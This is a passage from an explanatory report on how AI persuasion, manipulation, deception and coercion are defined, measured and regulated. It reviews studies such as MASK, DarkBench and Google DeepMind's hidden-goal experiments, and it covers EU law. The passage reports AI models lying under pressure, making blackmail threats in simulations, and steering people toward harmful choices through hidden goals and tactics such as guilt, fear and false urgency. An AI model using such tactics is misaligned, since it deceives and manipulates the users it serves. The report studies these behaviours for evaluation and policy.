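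Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested several of these techniques for a different purpose, which was to get people to sign real petitions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in total. In the second, conversations with models raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments by 20.6. Giving information about the issue was the best way to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, less than any of the other seven strategies. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause.

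Daniel is in a similar position, since he already agrees with the goal and needs help acting on it. But giving up smoking takes months, compared with a minute to sign a petition, so we can't predict from these figures how well his coach will work.

By most accounts, the coach is not manipulating the smoker. He knows what the coach is doing and has agreed to it, so it counts as persuasion under Carroll and colleagues' rule. It isn't manipulation under the trickery account either, because a smoker who has stopped worrying about his lungs probably worries too little. The coach also helps him act on his own reasons, which is the opposite of what Renzo describes.

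Daniel's permission has limits, however. He asked for help with cigarettes, so a coach that used his fear to sell him a premium plan would exceed what he agreed to. If it told him that one more cigarette would probably kill him, it would be deceiving him for his own good, and his request that it be hard on him doesn't clearly cover lies. It is less clear what the coach should do if he says on Monday, "Don't let me talk you out of this," and then on Thursday tells it to leave him alone. The safest reading is that he can always withdraw his consent, even if he later regrets it.

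To judge whether an emotional appeal is manipulative, it seems better to ask whether the emotion suits the facts, as fear suits smoking and texting while driving. Calling all non-rational influence manipulation would mean condemning the coach's photographs, road-safety films about texting at the wheel, and many moral appeals. Someone who holds that view can reply that "manipulation" is a neutral word and that these kinds are harmless, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would then need to know what separates the harmless kinds from the others.

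### Whether accurate persuasion respects people

The main dispute in this area is about accurate reasons, since emotional appeals can be unfair in obvious ways. Some people think that giving someone accurate reasons respects her even when the reasons all point one way. Simon describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it sharply from manipulation. An advocate doesn't have to make the opponent's case, and the listener may learn something. She may also be better off than with ordinary political advertising, which is often selective or misleading too.

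The other side replies that selection, scale and unequal skill can defeat a person's deliberation even if every sentence is true. The best evidence about skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a big international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000, but the AI models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead after the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

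The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at a debater's typing speed. Without the limit, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Conversations typically lasted around 14 minutes, so the AI without the limit made a claim about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

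These results weaken the claim that people could inspect the reasons, since people mostly had to take the reasons on trust. But people also take most of what a doctor tells them on trust, and we don't usually say that the doctor has manipulated them. Some evidence also suggests that the AI's speed didn't stop people from thinking. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the speed had stopped people from thinking, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'.

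Selection is a more serious problem, as the number game showed. A person can reason faultlessly from true examples and still reach a false conclusion if she doesn't know how they were chosen. Once she knows, she can allow for the selection or look for the other side. So it matters a lot whether Maya thinks she is talking to a campaign or to a neutral assistant. Participants in the study of voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so they had at least some warning.

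The argument from scale is about a company's power. If one company's model talks to millions of voters and argues more readily for some positions than for others, the company could tilt an election without mistreating any single voter. That would be a good reason to worry, but it wouldn't mean that the model manipulated Maya, just as a large circulation doesn't mean that a newspaper manipulates each of its readers.

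Respectful persuasion requires more than accuracy. The listener also needs to know that she is hearing one side, and to have enough time and access to other sources to check the claims that matter to her. A campaign chatbot that met these conditions would be hard to fault, however persuasive it was.

### From paid experiments to daily life

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation. Simon argues that outside the laboratory, the hard part is getting someone's attention. Few people who are mildly against a congestion charge will spend ten minutes discussing it with a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

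AI isn't always more persuasive than the methods campaigns already use. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), had 5,267 people either talk to a chatbot or watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The two were equally persuasive. This conflicts with the *Nature* study, in which chatbots did better than video advertisements usually do, and the difference may come from the models, the topics or the particular advertisements. Simon also reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that, including the expense of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods.

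The effects also shrink with time. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In another test from the same study, an AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

People may change their opinions without changing their behaviour. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't get the most people to sign. Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. Models that had strengthened people's belief in the theory had little effect on whether those people would share a post supporting it. Arguments against the theory had a large effect on what people would share,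 even among those whose beliefs hadn't changed.

These are good reasons to doubt that a campaign could change an election just by releasing a persuasive chatbot, but they apply much less to flattery, attachment and writing suggestions. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week without being paid to. A person who asks one about a quarrel with her sister, or lets it finish her sentences, has given it her attention before it influences her.

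## How each is measured, and what the measures mix up

In a conversation, an AI system may change someone's mind by arguing well, misleading them or making them feel guilty. Researchers can't tell these apart just by measuring whether people changed their minds, so they have to observe something different for each kind of influence.

To measure deception, researchers need to detect a gap between what the system represents as true and what it conveys. For coercion, they need to detect a conditional threat and show that the person complied because of it. For manipulation, they need to detect damage to how the person decided, which a transcript can't show directly. Even with Maya's chat log and the company's records, researchers couldn't tell whether she kept her subscription out of guilt, out of laziness, or because she remembered a feature she liked.

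Researchers measure manipulation indirectly. Some count suspicious features in a model's messages to measure its propensity, which is how often it uses a certain kind of influence. Others measure its efficacy, which is how much its messages change what people believe or do.

### The same hundred conversations, counted four ways

The numbers in this example are invented. Maya's budgeting company gives researchers 100 conversations between its assistant and customers who wanted to cancel. To keep the arithmetic simple, no conversation mixes two kinds of influence. The table shows how many conversations of each kind four different measures would flag.

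| What the assistant used | Conversations | Fact-checker | Test for false impressions | Guilt-cue counter | Broad definition of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Only misleading truths | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Only open appeals to guilt | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only threats | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, or 2 if the definition includes threats |
| Fair argument | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
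| Total flagged | 100 | 12 | 30 | 10 | 40, or 42 with threats |

The company could truthfully report a problem rate of 10%, 12%, 30%, 40% or 42%, depending on the measure. Two measures can also produce the same number by flagging entirely different cases. If both threats were weak enough to refuse, someone who defines manipulation as pressure short of coercion would flag 12 cases, made up of the 10 guilt appeals and the 2 threats. The fact-checker also flagged 12 cases, but none of these.

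The choice of measure also affects what counts as an improvement. Suppose the company retrains the assistant to pass the fact-check, and the assistant replaces its 12 false statements with true but misleading ones. The fact-checker's count falls from 12 to 0, but the number of false impressions stays at 30. Something similar happened in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, where the model stopped lying but began to talk people out of their trips.

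Measuring efficacy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 20 of the 58 customers who heard fair argument decided to stay, as did 15 of the other 42. An efficacy measure would count all 35, even though the assistant kept 20 of them honestly.

### Asking a model what it believes

A fact-checker compares a statement with the world, so it can't tell a lie from a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare the statement with the model's own belief instead. Each of their 1,500 test items concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test then has three steps:

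- The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for example while drafting a press statement.
- In separate conversations, it gets neutral questions about the same claim. The testers ask the main question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
- Another model works out which version of the claim each answer supports, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

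If the two differ, the model has lied. This test classifies some of the earlier cases correctly. Sartre's prisoner, who told the truth by accident while trying to mislead his interrogators, would count as a liar. An assistant that made up a new date each time Maya asked about her tax return would count as having no belief about the date, so its false answer would not be a lie.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

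Scores are much higher now. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page uses 500 private items, and its top honesty scores are about 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers still use the test. For example, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 includes a MASK result, which the company corrected five days after publishing the card.

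An honesty score of 96% means that the model lied on 4% of the items. The other 96% includes honest answers, but also items where the model dodged the question or had no stable belief. Scale Labs puts the share of these items at roughly 25% to 35%, depending on the model. If a model with a score of 96% dodged or lacked a belief on 30% of the items, it said what it believed on only 66%. It makes sense not to penalise a model for refusing to write a false press statement, since that is often the right response. But the score also treats a vague answer to a customer who asks whether her files are safe the same as an honest one.

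The test also doesn't check whether the model intends to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues write that they built this intent into the situations. In some of them, the model lies to its user. In others, the user has asked for the falsehood, for instance by requesting disinformation or the rest of a draft that already contains false claims. The user isn't deceived in those cases, though later readers might be. A lying rate therefore combines a model's willingness to deceive its user, which Maya would care about much more, with its willingness to help its user deceive someone else.

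MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, as Ren and colleagues state. Maya's assistant could send her the selected facts about tax fines and get a perfect score, because it believes every sentence. To catch this, a tester would have to compare what a typical reader would conclude from the message with what the model believes. In the invented example, MASK could find at most the 12 conversations with false statements, and fewer if some of those were honest mistakes.

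### A benchmark of manipulative design

"Dark patterns" are features of websites and apps that steer people against their own intentions, often for profit. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for the equivalent. The researchers gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, and had three of the models judge all the replies. On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48% of the conversations. They may not have been impartial, since the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models' replies.

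The six categories include very different kinds of influence, and one that may not be influence on the user at all.

| Category | Share of conversations | What the judges looked for | How it fits the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 79% | A summary or rewrite that changes the original meaning | Deception if intended; otherwise an error |
| User retention | 77% | Attempts to create a sense of friendship | Deception if the model pretends to be human; otherwise perhaps attachment or manipulation |
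| Harmful generation | 55% | Willingness to produce harmful content, such as advice on crime | Usually help with a harmful request |
| Anthropomorphization | 35% | Signs that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | Deception if the model knows better and means the user to believe it |
| Brand bias | 29% | Making the developer's products seem better | Misleading if undeserved; possibly a fair recommendation |
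| Sycophancy | 13% | Slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's existing views | Deception, if the model knows it is being dishonest |

Including harmful generation widens the gap between Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus. With all six categories, their averages are 59% and 33%, a gap of 26 points. Without harmful generation, the averages are about 53% and 37%, a gap of 16 points. Much of the original gap came from whether the models would comply with harmful requests, which has little to do with manipulating the person who makes them.

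The sycophancy figure also depends on the definition, and it is low partly because the judges looked for dishonesty. Cheng and colleagues instead measured how often models sided with people whom a forum had judged to be in the wrong, and found a rate of 51%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the prompts and models differed too, but either could be reported as a "sycophancy rate".

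Kran and colleagues chose prompts to provoke these behaviours and tested models that are now old, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often people meet the behaviours in ordinary use. They also didn't measure how the replies affected people. A friendly reply counts the same whether it would make a lonely person dependent on the chatbot or only annoy a busy one.

### Why there are so few tests of coercion

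In 2024, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* described the coercive capabilities of AI systems as "largely hypothetical" and concentrated on persuasion. The blackmail tests have since shown that models will make threats in simulations, but they mostly record the threat, not whether a person gave in to it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study specifically about coercion between AI agents. They found that agents told to use one form of influence often mixed in others.

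Coercion experiments on people are harder to justify. A researcher can let a chatbot argue with volunteers about railways but not threaten their jobs or marriages. A threat mild enough for an ethics board to approve, such as losing fifty cents of a bonus, usually leaves people an acceptable alternative, so the experiment would measure pressure instead of coercion.

Even a harmless experiment would need a comparison group. If, to use invented numbers again, 60 of 100 customers stay after the assistant threatens to lock them out, and 45 of another 100 stay after the same message without the threat, the threat probably accounts for about 15 of the 60. The researchers wouldn't know which 15, and they would still have to find out whether those customers had copies of their records. If they did, the threat pressured them but didn't coerce them.

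### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and what happens to people who talk to it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

In every study, participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two food supplements. Next, they either exchanged at least five messages with the model or read a set of information cards. Then they gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake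 bonus money on their chosen strategy. The health studies offered a consultation and a paid trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
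- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its prompt also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **No AI:** participants read cards that also favoured one side.

The frequency of manipulative cues is a proxy for process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced. Changes in belief and behaviour are a proxy for outcome harm, the damage that follows if the influence works. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't measure serious damage directly because causing it would be unethical.

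### The eight cues

The researchers chose eight cues with the help of outside experts. The definitions below are shortened, and the last column compares each cue with the concepts used in this report.

| Cue | What the model does | Relation to deception and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | Also deception, if the model knows this and the person believes it |
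| False urgency or scarcity | Pushes for a quick decision by stressing a deadline or shortage | Deception if the deadline is invented; otherwise pressure |
| Appeals to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or makes one up | Often deception about the risk |
| Appeals to guilt | Makes someone feel that acting, or failing to act, is wrong | Needs no false belief; manipulation if the guilt is unfitting |
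| Othering and maligning | Gives an outside group bad qualities or blames it unfairly | Often deception; sometimes only stirs up hostility |
| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in other people, institutions or the media | Depends on whether the doubt is justified |
| Doubt in perception | Makes someone question her own memory, abilities or point of view | Deception if it gives her a false belief about herself, as gaslighting does |
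| Social conformity pressure | Pushes someone to follow a group's norms | Pressure, not deception, if the group really has those norms |

The study defines deception as a kind of manipulation, so the overlap is consistent with its definition. But a single cue rate can't distinguish deception from pressure. A model that made false promises in 10% of its replies would get the same score as one that truthfully told people in 10% of its replies that their neighbours disagreed with them.

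The list also has no cue for flattery or for misleading truths as such. Most of the selected facts that the assistant sent Maya would not be counted unless a judge decided that they exaggerated a danger.

Judges also find the cues hard to recognise. The researchers used a language model to look for them, and it was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set of harder cases. The human raters may not have been right either. The researchers measured agreement on a small sample of the hard cases, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts scored 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with ordinary raters, so experts and ordinary raters agreed no more than they would have by guessing.

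### Cue rates and changed minds

The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, because that was where they had checked the judge. When the model was instructed to use the cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Fear, guilt and othering were the most common cues.

In a separate set of conversations with simulated participants, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. A third version of the model, which had no hidden goal and only had to help the participant decide, used cues in 1.9% of its replies. The simulated conversations clearly differ from the real ones, but they suggest that a persuasive goal is enough to produce some of these tactics.

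The study reports efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. Among people who started out against the promoted side of a policy and read the cards, 174 switched sides and 379 didn't, so the odds of switching were 174/379, or 0.46. Among those who talked to the model without explicit steering, 232 switched and 276 didn't, so the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds of switching were the same in both groups.

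The share of people who switched rose by about half, from 31% to 46%, so the odds ratio of 1.83 doesn't mean that 83% more people switched. The table gives approximate shares for all four outcomes in the policy studies and, in brackets, the odds ratios compared with the cards.

| Outcome on the promoted side | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| View became much stronger, among those already on that side or neutral | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
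| Switched sides, among those opposed | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |

Telling the model to use the cues more than tripled their frequency, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Across all three subjects, they differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health. The cues might explain those differences, but nobody counted the cues in the finance and health studies.

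Individual cues had mixed associations with success. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. They were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Appeals to guilt may not have caused this resistance, because a model may, as people do, turn to guilt when someone is already resisting its arguments. The researchers also didn't correct these results for the number of correlations they tested.

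### What the efficacy figures leave open

The efficacy measure also counts honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy. Someone who opposed high-speed rail might have switched because the model pointed out a real benefit she hadn't considered. Even if the model did manipulate her, it is hard to say that switching sides on a disputed policy was bad for her.

A smaller problem is that the threshold for switching ignores how far people move. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 has switched sides, but someone who goes from 10 to 45 has not, although the model influenced the second person much more.

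Because the cards were one-sided, the odds ratios compare the model with another form of persuasion rather than with no persuasion. This makes the health results hard to interpret. The cards there took the form of reviews from other users, and 46% of those who had preferred the other supplement switched after reading them, compared with 41% after talking to the model with only a hidden goal and 55% when it had instructions to use the cues. In finance, 35% switched after reading the cards, while 62% and 65% switched in the two AI conditions. The model may have been poor at selling supplements, or the reviews may have been very good at it.

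People's beliefs and actions didn't always change together. Indian participants were more willing than the others to sign up or spend money in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their views. Measuring only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions.

The most serious difficulty is that the model had a hidden goal in both AI conditions, including the one that was supposed to involve less manipulation. Participants thought they were learning about a subject, and in the policy studies they rated the model without explicit steering an average of 3.64 out of 5 for making it a priority to help them decide well. On Susser and colleagues' view, someone who is steered towards a goal she doesn't know about may be manipulated even if every message looks fair. If so, much of the influence in the 91.2% of replies without a cue could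 be manipulative as well, and the cue counter would miss it because nothing in the wording reveals it.

That could also explain the similar outcomes. If people lower their guard because they think the model is neutral, the hidden goal may account for most of the effect, and the guilt and fear may add little. The study can't confirm this because it had no condition in which the model announced its goal.

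### A smaller study with better and worse choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that allows a closer look at hidden goals. Its 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations, either about money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones, which in the emotional situations included blaming oneself and withdrawing.

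Participants talked to one of three AI agents. One tried to help them, one had a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a set of tactics from research on manipulation. In the emotional situations, people shifted towards a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only the hidden aim, and 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics. In the financial situations, they did so about 60% of the time with each of the two manipulative agents. For the helpful agent, the figure is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results.

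This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that adding tactics often makes little difference. But the 233 people were split between two topics and three agents, which left about 39 in each group, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The tactics did seem to make the influence easier to spot. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only a hidden aim.

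A harmful change is easier to identify when people choose between one good option and three bad ones than when they choose between disputed policies. The comparison group also talked to a chatbot, so the results don't depend on how persuasive a set of cards is. But that chatbot, the helpful agent, steered people towards the good option. The gap between the groups therefore combines the damage done by the manipulative agents with the help that their users missed.

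The experiment doesn't separate manipulation from deception either. The agent with tactics made up information in 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones. Its most common tactic in both subjects was making people feel good, which accounted for 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems, while guilt trips accounted for only 5.1%. Google DeepMind's eight cues include guilt but nothing that clearly covers making people feel good, so a judge using that list might have found little manipulation in this agent's replies.

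### Getting closer to the decision

If one option is better than another whatever happens, choosing the worse one is good evidence that something went wrong. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in this way. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Both chatbots would count as persuasive on a test of efficacy alone, although one helped people and the other cost them money.

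We still can't tell from a bad choice alone what caused it. *The Illusion of Choice* also used decisions with a known right answer, and found that a manipulated AI system lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The system had been given false sources and told to slant how it presented the evidence, so the drop combines the effects of deception through false content with those of framing. Costello and colleagues came closer to separating such effects by requiring a model to argue accurately and measuring how much of its influence remained.

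Researchers can also reveal the influence and test whether it still works. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface called DISARM, which pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's goal than those of people who saw no warnings. In early interviews about the design, one person said the labels clarified a pressure they had sensed but couldn't explain.

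This tests the decision process more directly than counting cues does. If people stop following advice once they understand how it is meant to influence them, the advice probably depended on their not understanding it, which is very close to what Susser and colleagues mean by manipulation.

Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. When Greubel and colleagues presented their chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest, it influenced people just as much as without the disclosure. A general statement that a bank has an interest may be easier to ignore than a label on a particular sentence. The result is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. If the bank concealed nothing else, its customers had the information they needed to be on their guard, and some still chose a fund that was worse in every outcome. Defenders of the trickery account can say that the chatbot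 gave them a false belief about the fund or drew their attention to the wrong things.

Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative model, so it didn't test whether a warning would also make people reject good advice. Putting the same kind of warning on an honest adviser's messages would show how much of the 78% came from exposing manipulation and how much from making people distrust whatever they were told.

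## How laws and company rules separate the three

A regulator has to decide whether a company broke a rule, while an experimenter who isn't sure what to count can report several measures. The regulator's decision depends on how the rule groups manipulation, deception and coercion. European legislators have grouped the three in at least two ways, and AI companies have used other groupings.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

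The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and Article 5 lists the practices it forbids outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that supply an AI system in the EU and to those that use one. They breach it only if four things are true:

- **Technique:** the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques."
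- **Objective or effect:** the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- **Impaired decision:** it works by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- **Significant harm:** the result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main guide to the article is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the Commission published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. The guidelines don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

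The Commission's original proposal for the Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added the words "manipulative" and "deceptive" through amendments. The Act defines neither word, so the guidelines supply the definitions. A manipulative technique is designed to, or objectively aims to, influence or control someone's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. It typically exploits cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or the person's situation. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

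The word "effect" makes this broader than the traditional definition of deception, which excludes honest mistakes. The guidelines therefore add an exception for hallucinations. A system that incidentally presents false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. Under the test for functional intent, an assistant that simply made up Maya's tax deadline would not count as deceptive, but the Commission would also consider the provider's precautions.

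It treats manipulation the same way. Article 5 says "purposefully", but the guidelines explain that no human needs to have intended the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from rewards based on human feedback. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider took suitable precautions. The crying piggy bank would be hard to call incidental, because the algorithm was built to find whatever keeps customers.

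Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, either. The guidelines also cover people who notice the influence but can't control or resist it, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the article as aimed at cases where people don't notice. Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation must be covert, would classify guilt that a person can't resist as coercion. It is less certain whether the guidelines cover someone who notices a guilt trip, could resist it and gives in anyway.

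A true but misleading statement can fall under more than one part of the ban. The guidelines list misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest, as an example of a subliminal technique. An assistant that talks about tax fines to keep a customer from thinking of downloading her files is also presenting misleading information, which makes the technique deceptive. An authority wouldn't have to choose between the two categories, because the article covers combinations.

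### Vulnerable people and significant harm

Article 5(1)(b) adds a second ban, on AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, calls the two bans complementary. The second can apply even if the system uses no manipulative or deceptive technique and doesn't impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. It resembles Rudinow's idea of playing on a weakness, but the weakness must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

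That list would cover a chatbot that pressed a man with large debts to take out another loan, because it would be exploiting his economic situation. It doesn't include gullibility, even though the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues gave harmful encouragement to users who seemed gullible. Loneliness isn't listed either, but a lonely person's age or circumstances might bring him within the list. Where the list doesn't apply, an authority would have to use the first ban and identify a technique.

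Both bans require significant harm, so in Akbulut and colleagues' terms, process harm is never enough without actual or likely outcome harm. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and includes harm that builds up over time. A companion app that keeps a user chatting for an extra minute or two one evening falls far short of this threshold, but it might meet it if it used the same tactics every night until the user had lost sleep and friends.

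### Why an honest threat may escape

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention coercion, but the European Commission writes in its guidelines that a material distortion of behaviour involves "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception that goes beyond lawful persuasion." One could argue from this that a threat is a manipulative technique, since it undermines free choice.

The requirement of an impaired decision makes that difficult. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires an understanding of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the effects the AI system may have on the person's behaviour. Maya has this understanding when the company really will lock her out of her records and the assistant tells her so. She knows her options, but one of them has become very bad. Most philosophers agree that coerced people can reason perfectly well, and a regulator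 who shared that view would have to conclude that her ability to make an informed decision was intact.

If the company had no way to lock Maya out, its threat would be false information, and so a deceptive technique. Under a literal reading of Article 5(1)(a), the company would therefore be worse off making an empty threat than a real one. That would be absurd if the article were the only law on the subject, but according to the guidelines, a practice the AI Act doesn't prohibit can still be illegal under other EU law.

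### Misleading and aggressive practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, separates two kinds of wrong. Articles 6 and 7 cover misleading practices. A business misleads people if it gives them false information, presents correct information in a way that is likely to deceive them, or leaves out important information they need. According to the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that accurate information can mislead.

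Articles 8 and 9 deal with aggressive practices, which use "harassment, coercion, including the use of physical force, or undue influence." The directive doesn't define coercion, but it defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Undue influence covers some of what philosophers call pressure.

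In a 2019 case about the telephone company Orange Polska, customers had to sign a contract while the courier who brought it waited at the door. The Court of Justice held that this wasn't aggressive in itself but could become so if the courier added to the pressure, for example by warning that anyone who delayed would get worse terms later.

The AI Act's phrase about appreciably impairing an informed decision comes almost word for word from this directive's general definition of distorted consumer behaviour. The directive has a separate test for aggressive practices, under which a practice must significantly impair the consumer's "freedom of choice or conduct." This second test is the one that fits threats, but legislators did not include it in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act.

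The directive has no category called manipulation, so lawyers have to fit manipulative tactics under one of its two headings or under its general ban on unfair practices. However, its annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances includes one kind of guilt trip, in which a trader explicitly tells a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if the consumer doesn't buy. Nobody has to prove that the consumer felt guilty or decided badly for this practice to be unfair.

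Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Like the AI Act, it lists manipulation alongside deception without defining manipulation. It does not require significant harm, and its reference to free decisions leaves more room to cover pressure.

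However, the article applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A budgeting app with a chat window is probably not such a service. The article excludes practices that consumer law or data protection law already covers. The best-known penalty under the article also concerned deception. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including the use of a blue checkmark that suggested X had verified an account when its owner had only paid for it.

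### Maya's replies under two EU laws

If EU law applied to Maya, none of the assistant's five replies would breach Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, because ten dollars a month is too small a loss. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold. Its test is whether a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and a decision to keep a subscription counts.

In the AI Act column below, the app also holds Maya's savings, and she will probably lose most of them if she stays. Without this added harm, the harm threshold would hide any other differences between the two laws.

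| Reply | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), with her savings at risk | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, at ten dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | No breach | No breach |
| False warning that her records will vanish | Breach: deceptive technique | Breach: misleading |
| Selected truths about tax fines | Probable breach: misleading information, or misdirection | Probable breach: misleading, because it hides the free download |
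| Plea of loneliness | Uncertain: it exploits guilt, but may not reduce an average customer's ability to decide by enough | Uncertain: undue influence requires a position of power; misleading if average customers would believe the plea |
| Real lockout | Probably no breach: she understands her options | Probable breach: aggressive |

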